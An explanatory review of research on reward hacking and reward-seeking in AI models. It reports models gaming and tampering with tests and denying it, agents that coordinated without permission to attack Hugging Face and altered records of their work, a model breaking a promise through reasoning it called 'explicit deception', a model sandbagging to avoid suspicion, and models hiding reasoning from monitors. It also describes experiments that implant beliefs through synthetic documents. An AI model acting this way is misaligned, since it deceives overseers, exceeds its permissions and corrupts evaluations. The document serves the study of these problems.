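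Models' written reasoning sometimes refers to the tests directly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's review *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes OpenAI models deciding to cheat during training. One noticed that the tests gave its program an empty input and checked only the output, so it made the program report success whenever the input was empty. Another wrote, "This hack can satisfy the test." These models represented the tests and chose code to pass them, so they were not acting on reflex alone. The word "hack" may suggest that the second model knew it was cheating, though programmers also use the word for any crude fix.

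Often there is no such reasoning to read. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating attempted to cheat, often without reasoning about it in its written thoughts, and that the models did not reliably report it when asked. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) adds that AISI tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit what they had done.

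A model that cheats without mentioning it in its written reasoning may be acting out of habit, or it may have reasoned about cheating without writing that down. A denial is just as ambiguous, because a model that wants a good score has a motive to lie, and one that sincerely thinks its method was allowed will also say it didn't cheat. Asking the model exactly how it got its answer would be more useful, because a model that sees nothing wrong with its method has no reason to leave anything out.

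### Do newer models cheat less?

METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task rules out. In one task, Sol made intermediate submissions with hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

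Cheating on this scale made it hard to measure what Sol could do. METR normally estimates the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. For Sol, the estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these estimates robust.

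Sol's hidden code is also evidence about motive. To extract information from a secret test suite, a model has to notice that the suite exists, plan a way to learn about it and use what it learns. A habit of writing lists of expected answers wouldn't produce this behavior. A broader habit of probing the test environment might, but such a habit becomes more like a goal the more flexibly it adapts to new obstacles.

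Some more recent models do much better on at least one test. The security company Gray Swan began publishing a comparison of leading models in December 2026. Its test of reward hacking has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The news site InternetUA (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven best places.

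OpenAI reports a similar improvement in its own tests. When it simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The company credits changes throughout Astra's training, from the choice of pretraining text to the grading during reinforcement learning.

Gray Swan defines hacking broadly. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. The agent may have cared only about finishing the task, or it may have wrongly believed that nobody needed the file. Other tests use narrower definitions. *EvilGenie* (2025), a set of coding problems, looks for hacking by running extra tests that the agent hasn't seen, checking whether it edited the test files, and asking a language model to judge its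 code. The judge worked so well in clear cases that the extra tests added little. None of these methods can determine why an agent tampered with or gamed the tests.

A low rate of cheating could mean that training removed the motive, or that the model now cheats only when it doesn't expect anyone to notice. METR found Sol's misbehaviour partly reassuring because it was so open. It would worry more about future models that showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection. One reason for this concern was that Sol had sometimes told another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

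*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes a claim that cheating on unimportant tasks suggests a model will behave worse when more is at stake. This is plausible if the model has a general goal, such as getting a high score. It is less plausible if the model has a narrow habit. If the model misunderstood the task, higher stakes might lead it to ask what the user meant.

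### What else a model learns when it learns to hack

One way to find out what a model has learned from hacking is to test it where there is nothing to hack. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They first trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real Anthropic training tasks vulnerable to those cheats. The model learned to use the cheats.

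The researchers also tested the model on six measures of misconduct unrelated to passing those tests. All six rose at about the point when the model began to hack regularly. They did not rise in a comparison model trained on the same tasks with hacking discouraged. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, the hacking model tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. When asked a simple question about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about pretending to be better behaved than it was.

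A habit of cheating on tests doesn't predict any of this. A desire for high scores might explain the sabotage, because the sabotaged code was for detecting reward hacking. But it doesn't explain why the model also became more willing to cooperate with malicious users. The model may have learned something more general from its own conduct, for example that it is the sort of AI that breaks rules.

Inoculation prompting tests this idea. MacDiarmid and colleagues repeated the training but told the model in its instructions that hacking was acceptable. The model still hacked in more than 99% of cases, but its other misconduct was 75–90% lower. The same cheats earned the same rewards in both versions, so the large difference in the model's other behavior came from whether the cheats broke the rules.

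One of their prompts told the model that its task was just to make the grading script pass. That instruction makes the wrong belief from the day-of-the-week example true. A model that then returns a list of expected answers has done what the user asked, so rewarding it doesn't necessarily teach it to act against users' wishes. But the result doesn't show what the model wanted while it was hacking, since it would have hacked in either case.

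Permission can also reduce later hacking when models learn from examples rather than by reinforcement. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues (2025) trained models on programs that worked only for the given tests, and added a request for such a program to each training prompt. Without the request, these models were less likely to write such programs than models trained on the same examples with ordinary prompts. They seem to have learned to write test-specific code when asked. One could call this a conditional habit or a desire to follow instructions, but it isn't simply a desire for tests to pass.

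### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person directed the attack. Both figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, who examined the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices.

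In its first account, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution and willing to go to extreme lengths for a narrow testing goal. A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explained in more detail that the agents were trying to cheat, rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198.

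Training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it into its answer and earned reward. Cheating like this became more common during training runs that contributed to the incident.

Meinke sees the incident as an example of how badly reward-seeking generalises. Nobody had rewarded the models for attacking Hugging Face, so Meinke argues that they must have worked out that doing so would help them get a high score. The agents' reasoning strongly supports this. Most of them had already found the correct answer by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. They continued the attack, in some cases for days, to deal with a check that the scorer did not make. METR likewise concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly about understanding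 the scorer rather than stealing answers.

This is strong evidence that the agents didn't simply want to find the answers. It also shows that a wrong goal and a wrong belief can occur together. The agents were wrong about the scorer, so their extra work gained them nothing. They could still have been seeking reward, because reward-seeking depends on what an agent believes will score well.

The agents also tried to alter the records of their own work to hide how they got their answers. OpenAI found that these attempts were aimed at the automatic grader, with little sign that the agents were trying to fool human reviewers. If the agents wanted approval, they probably wanted it from the grader rather than from people.

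But a wish for a high score doesn't explain everything. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and others abandoned their tasks to do whatever seemed useful to the "swarm". An agent that wanted only its own score would have had little reason to do this unless it expected help in return. By OpenAI's account, the gap between training and the attack was also smaller than Meinke suggests. Training had rewarded some agents for getting around restrictions and communicating through improvised channels, so part of the attack may have extended those habits.

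*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated how the incident began. It placed agents in a simulated environment where half of them could not finish their tasks, and those agents asked for help on a channel nobody had assigned to them. In one control condition, none of 70 agents did so. An agent might ask for help because it wants a high score, wants to complete its task or has learned to ask when stuck. This step is therefore better evidence of the situation that prompts such behaviour than of the motive.

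At least two of the agents had not misunderstood what they were allowed to do. In reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent called the attack arguably unauthorised and possibly risky, then cited its goal of finding a solution. Another recognised that its task did not cover outside systems and paused until a different agent told it to go ahead, though it may have deferred to what looked like an instruction. Fortune (2026) suggests that the agents may not have considered the attack cheating, and reports that a Hugging Face employee who studied it thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some others probably never considered whether the attack was allowed.

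In later tests, OpenAI found that the software and standing instructions it uses in its products could make the models more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. If the models wanted a high score above all, the instructions must have changed what they expected to score well. It is at least as likely that the models had several competing motives and the instructions changed which one prevailed.

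### Which explanations the evidence can exclude

Hacking rates measure how often a system takes a shortcut and under what conditions. They can't rule out any of the three explanations, and a rate of zero doesn't rule out reward-seeking.

If a model continues to hack after a clear instruction not to, we can rule out that it misunderstood what the user wanted. A later admission is weaker evidence that it understood. If the model stops, we can rule out only that the hacking was a habit that instructions don't affect.

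A model that takes several steps to find an unfamiliar shortcut isn't just following a narrow habit. If it also reasons about a scorer, it has some goal, provided that its actions follow the reasoning even where the reasoning is mistaken, as they did when the agents tried to get past a check that didn't exist. But neither kind of evidence can show whether the model wanted the score for its own sake. It may have wanted to complete the task and treated the scorer as the authority on whether it had. Turner's objection that hacking doesn't reveal a desire for reward itself therefore still stands.

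The inoculation experiments exclude a different assumption, that we can read off what a model has learned from which actions earned reward.

A desire to complete the task and a desire for the score are the hardest explanations to separate, because the score is usually evidence that the task is complete. An experimenter could separate them by giving a model a task it can complete honestly, stating plainly what the user wants, and then changing only what the model believes the scorer will reward.

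## Experiments that change what a model believes is rewarded

In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published a similar experiment. They changed what a model believed its grader rewards and checked whether its behaviour changed. Apollo Research considers a model more reward-seeking the more its behaviour depends on these beliefs. A model may also be more reward-seeking on coding tasks than in ordinary conversation.

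### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The researchers gave the model beliefs about its grader through synthetic document fine-tuning. They trained it further on invented articles, memos and transcripts that treat a claim as true. The model picks up the claim much as it picks up other facts from text, so the later prompt doesn't need to mention it. Stating the beliefs in the prompt would have been simpler, but they were false and rather silly, for example that OpenAI's leadership insists on a certain kind of loop, and a model might not have believed them. A capable model might also have recognised the statement as a test.

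The claims were about three choices that programmers make in the language Python:

- building a list in one line (a "comprehension") or step by step in a loop
- putting text in double or single quotation marks
- catching errors and carrying on, or stopping as soon as something goes wrong.

The researchers chose these features because neither option is more correct, so a model has little reason to switch except to match someone's preference. They invented preferences and attributed them to four authorities: the grader, the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership, and EU law. They expected EU law to matter least to a model writing code, so they used it as a control.

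To compare the grader with users, for example, they proceeded as follows:

1. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops.
2. They trained a second copy on documents in which these preferences are swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences.
4. They counted how often each copy used comprehensions.

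Each authority had about 4,600 documents, and the researchers matched the total length of the two sides. Both copies of the model therefore read about as much text favouring comprehensions as text favouring loops. The documents never describe an AI acting on anyone's preferences, because the model might have imitated that behaviour.

### Why the grader needs an opponent

In early trials, the researchers taught models only one authority's preference at a time, and the results were misleading. One model, which had learned to please OpenAI's leadership, began to write comprehensions after training on documents about an EU regulation that favours them. In its reasoning, it concluded that the leadership would want to comply with EU law. Models trained to please different authorities changed their behaviour by about the same amount, whichever authority the documents described, so the researchers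 couldn't tell from the change whom a model was trying to please.

The researchers call this belief transfer. A model that only wants to help users could do the same. If it learns that graders reward comprehensions, it may reasonably infer that users like them too. Documents in which users prefer loops make that inference much harder.

### Measuring the gap

Let $p$ be the rate at which a copy uses a feature, such as comprehensions, if it has learned that the grader prefers that feature and another authority prefers the alternative. Let $q$ be the rate for the copy that has learned the reverse. The simplest measure is the difference between the two copies:

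$$p-q.$$

A positive difference means the model follows the grader's view over the other authority's. If the model favors comprehensions regardless of either authority's view, both copies use them equally often and the difference is zero.

This measure works badly for a feature that a model nearly always or nearly never uses, because the rate has little room to change. The main results therefore use the difference in log-odds,

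$$\Delta=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

If $k$ of $n$ programs have the feature, the researchers estimate the rate as $(k+1)/(n+2)$, which keeps the logarithm finite when $k$ is 0 or $n$.

Suppose each copy writes 298 programs. The copy that believes the grader prefers comprehensions uses them in 269, and the other copy uses them in 149. (These numbers are invented.) The two rates are then $270/300=0.9$ and $150/300=0.5$, so

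$$\Delta=\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}-\ln\frac{0.5}{0.5}\approx 2.20-0=2.20.$$

Rates of 99% and 90% would give a similar gap, 2.40, although they differ by only 9 percentage points.

### Models trained to please a known authority

To check the method, the researchers needed models whose goals they already knew, so they trained three from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. Models deliberately trained to have a known trait are called model organisms. For each, the researchers first instructed gpt-oss-120b to serve one authority in tasks where the three disagreed, and kept the runs in which it did. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing this authority looked like its own goal, and trained it on the result.

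On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority for all three models. For example, when the grader's and users' preferences conflicted, the grader-pleasing model used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often if it believed the grader preferred them. On three other sets of tasks, the method still worked for two of the models, but the user-pleasing model followed the grader's preferences slightly more than users'.

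The researchers attribute the exception to this particular model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the user-pleasing version had learned its role least well. When asked directly, it named users as its priority 82% of the time, while the other two named their own authorities 99% and 94% of the time. This explanation is plausible, but a single gap could still be misleading, because the documents about graders, for instance, might be more believable than those about users. A change in the gap from one version of a model to another is better evidence when both were trained on the same documents, because such a bias should affect both. The user-pleasing model's gap did move towards users on all four sets of tasks.

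*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier model organism, which was trained to exploit biases in reward models. According to Apollo Research, its training also used synthetic documents to instil beliefs about what reward models prefer, and the model then behaved accordingly. So a model can act on beliefs about a reward model that it acquired only from documents. But because this model was trained to exploit the biases, it isn't evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning produces the same tendency.

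### What changed during o3's training

The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training, so none of the checkpoints is the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three features and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

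On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the grader was compared with users, the leadership or EU law. In each case, the estimated probability that the gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first rounded to 1.000. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints are unlikely to have merely become more responsive to authorities in general.

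The increase was clearest on short Python problems and less consistent on realistic programming exercises. The gap between grader and users probably shrank on coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, where the estimated probability of an increase was 0.171. Apollo Research doesn't know why, but the models may have been less reward-seeking on these tasks or less likely to recall the documents.

Recall is also the most serious rival explanation for the overall trend. The last checkpoint might have followed the grader more often only because it remembered the grader's preference more often. On ten of the sets of tasks, among the fifth of replies with the longest reasoning, the last checkpoint mentioned the instilled preferences in about 11% and the first in about 1%. The gap still grew when the researchers counted only replies that recalled the preferences correctly. But on each of those ten sets,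 this left at most 1.1% of the first checkpoint's replies, so the check is weaker than it looks from its high estimated probabilities (at least 0.997).

It is also hard to draw conclusions about desire because, when the models mentioned anyone's preferences, they almost always mentioned the grader's. In one published example, the last checkpoint recalled that graders like single quotation marks, but not that the leadership likes double ones. It may never have considered the conflict the researchers had set up. It could have taken the grader's preference as a sign of good style, which brings back the problem of belief transfer.

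The researchers found similarly lopsided recall in their model organisms, and argue that it reflects what a model is trying to achieve. After training on conflicting preferences, the leadership-pleasing model correctly reported EU law's preference only 27% of the time. When they repeated the training without the leadership's documents, it reported that preference correctly every time. The model could evidently learn the fact, but a preference that mattered more to it interfered. Some philosophers explain desire partly in terms of attention, and on their view selective recall might itself be a sign of what a model wants. But a model can pay attention to graders without caring about their approval for its own sake.

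### Promises and falsified reports

The researchers also ran a version with higher stakes than coding style. They made half of the copies believe that the grader rewards completing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. For the other half, they swapped these preferences. They then gave the models a coding task that requires a restricted editing tool. To get the necessary access, a model must promise a supervisor never to use the tool. It can then keep the promise and leave the task unfinished, or break the promise and finish the task.

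The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise. The last column is calculated from the rounded rates using the log-odds formula.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before this training as in the 87% condition, so the large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. In that condition, the documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished, so the late checkpoint went against its developers' supposed wishes by keeping its promise. If honesty itself had been its main goal, it should have kept its promise in both conditions.

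In one run of this experiment, the model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, and considered admitting that it couldn't finish. It then reasoned that the unit tests would fail and the grader would mark it down. It described its plan in its reasoning as "explicit deception", then made the promise and broke it. The researchers picked this run as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often models reason this way.

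They found the same pattern in a second scenario, where a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report to a regulator. Beliefs about the grader changed the early checkpoint's behaviour a little and the late checkpoint's a lot.

A fixed habit of finishing tasks can't explain these results, because both copies of a checkpoint started with the same habits. The late checkpoint might have a more flexible habit of doing whatever it believes will be marked well. On a simple action-based theory of desire, such a disposition is a desire for approval. Calling it only a habit requires a stricter theory, perhaps one on which desire involves a particular kind of internal state.

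### Training a model to hack

A model can cheat without seeking reward, so the researchers also checked whether training a model to cheat makes it more reward-seeking. They tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to pass coding tests by tampering with the test files. One was based on gpt-oss-120b and the other on Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model.

Changing which style the grader preferred shifted the original gpt-oss-120b's use of comprehensions toward that preference by an average of 33 points, and the hacking version's by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose only from 2 points in the original to 15 in the hacking version. This fits Redwood Research's impression that the gpt-oss model learned reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned about reward more explicitly.

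The synthetic documents never mentioned test files or any other exploit. Learning only to edit test files would not explain why the models started writing the kind of list a grader likes, so they seem to have learned something more general about satisfying graders. This is the study's best evidence that rewarding one kind of cheating can produce a broader tendency, although it comes from two models and mostly from short problems. The result also fits the earlier finding that models that learn to hack misbehave in unrelated ways.

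### When a model suspects a test

The researchers also tried stating the preferences in the prompt, which is easier and can detect reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues describe a late o3 checkpoint that was asked for a random odd number. The prompt included a stray note that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model returned 4.

But the method produced inconsistent estimates of how reward-seeking each checkpoint was. When the user's message contained the preferences, the grader's advantage over users was 56 points at the early checkpoint and 69 at the late one, while its advantage over the leadership was 50 and 48 points, respectively. When the preferences appeared in the system or developer instructions instead, the grader's advantages were larger at the early checkpoint.

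Apollo Research thinks the most likely reason is that the late checkpoint reasons more about what a test might be for. In one case, it reasoned that the grader liked double quotation marks but that the test might be about obeying the leadership even if that meant a lower grade, and it used single ones. GPT-5.5, which had been through safety training, was even easier to influence. With the preferences in the user's message, it favoured the grader by 19 points in one comparison and 40 in the other. After the researchers added a one-line label hinting at a hidden purpose, it leaned slightly against the grader in both.

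A model that wants high marks will side with users if it suspects that the real examiner rewards loyalty to them. It then behaves exactly like a model that cares about users, which is a problem for any behavioural test of reward-seeking.

With synthetic documents, the prompt contains no suspicious conflict, but a model could still notice something odd about its beliefs. The researchers searched about 80,000 replies for signs of this and found only one, from a hacking model that wondered whether what it knew about the grader was a "red herring". The search could only find doubts that a model wrote down. Apollo Research accepts that more capable models may recognise implanted beliefs and hide their real preferences.

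The case for preferring documents to prompts is partly circular. The researchers expected reward-seeking to increase during training, and one of their reasons for distrusting the prompt method is that it didn't show an increase. They also have independent reasons. The late checkpoint did worse than the early one on a standard test of instruction-following, and weaker instruction-following would shrink its gaps whatever it wanted. But the document method also needed a lot of adjustment before it gave reliable results. If it found no reward-seeking in a new model, that might only mean the documents hadn't worked.

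### Awareness of graders inside Claude

Anthropic has examined the internal activity of its Claude models for signs that they represent a grader during training. This evidence doesn't depend on what the models write. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward* reports that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity indicated that it was aware of being graded, although neither the prompt nor the reply mentioned grading. Anthropic had already looked for such unspoken awareness in April 2026, in training transcripts of Claude Mythos Preview.

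Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that awareness of graders in Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same weights, increased during training, was lower in deployment settings, and varied between kinds of coding task. Digital Applied (2026) reports hidden awareness in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of cheating, with 6% actively exploitative.

Anthropic also tested whether this awareness affects the model's behavior. Researchers can "steer" a model by adding or suppressing a pattern in its internal activity while it works. Steering Mythos 5 against grader awareness changed how it communicated in coding environments. According to Digital Applied, grader awareness affected hedging and displays of openness but not the code itself. Apollo Research adds that steering also lowered the model's reward in training.

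So the representation of a grader influences at least some of the model's choices, which a probe alone could not establish. But this doesn't show that the model wants the grader's approval. Even someone who only wants to be understood would write differently for an examiner than for a colleague. Suppressing grader awareness changes whether the model believes it has a grader at all. The experiment with synthetic documents is more informative about motive because it keeps the grader and changes only what the grader likes. Højmark and colleagues similarly describe Anthropic's results as evidence of grader awareness, not as direct measures of reward-seeking.

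One incident suggests that a model does not always seek the highest score. Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". If it had wanted only the highest score and expected no further check, it would have submitted the correct answers. It may have wanted a good score that would survive an inspection, or above all not to be caught.

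Written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to such motives. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates how often its models recognise tests, partly because monitors that read a model's reasoning miss anything the model doesn't write down. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the model as among the most capable the company had tested at controlling what its reasoning contains.

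### Wanting approval, a score or survival

The late o3 checkpoint's behaviour is hard to reconcile with wanting only to help users or to do what its developers intend. On the tasks tested, its beliefs about the grader often influenced it more than what it had learned about everyone else. This may not hold elsewhere, because most of the tasks were short and all the checkpoints came from one training run. The study also didn't test every authority that might have had more influence than the grader, such as OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave. The researchers didn't check broadly whether training on the documents had changed the models in other ways.

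Even these tasks don't distinguish between three of the original candidates for what the model wants, because the documents link them. If the grader prefers comprehensions, writing them wins its approval, earns a higher score and is more likely to be reinforced. A model that wants any one of these outcomes will write comprehensions, and so will a schemer that expects a high score to protect its influence. The measure counts all of these models as reward-seeking.

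The same method could separate them if the documents broke the links. Suppose users are happy with either style, and researchers instil one of two sets of beliefs:

- **Approval against score.** Human graders prefer loops, but a known fault in the software gives comprehensions the higher score. The developers never train on these episodes or use them to decide which models to keep.
- **Score against survival.** A program gives comprehensions the higher score, but the developers ignore it. An old rule that nobody likes makes them reinforce and keep models that write loops.

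As before, a second copy in each case would learn the opposite preferences, to cancel out any general liking for one style. The candidates then lead to different predictions:

| What the model wants | Approval against score | Score against survival |
|---|---|---|
| To help the user | No preference | No preference |
| A grader's approval for its own sake | Loops | No preference |
| A high score for its own sake | Comprehensions | Comprehensions |
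| To be reinforced and kept | No preference | Loops |

A model that wants approval or a high score only so that it will be kept in service belongs in the last row, so the experiment would distinguish it from a model that wants either as an end in itself. The experiment wouldn't distinguish a schemer from a model that wants to stay in service as an end in itself. To do that, researchers would need some idea of the schemer's goal, so that they could convince it that staying in service wouldn't help achieve that goal.

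Using these beliefs in an experiment would be difficult because they are more complicated than "graders like comprehensions", and the o3 checkpoints often failed to recall even that while they worked. A model that showed no preference in either case might want to help, or might not be using what it had learned. Researchers would have to confirm that it recalled the whole arrangement during the task, without reminding it in a way that made the task look like a test.
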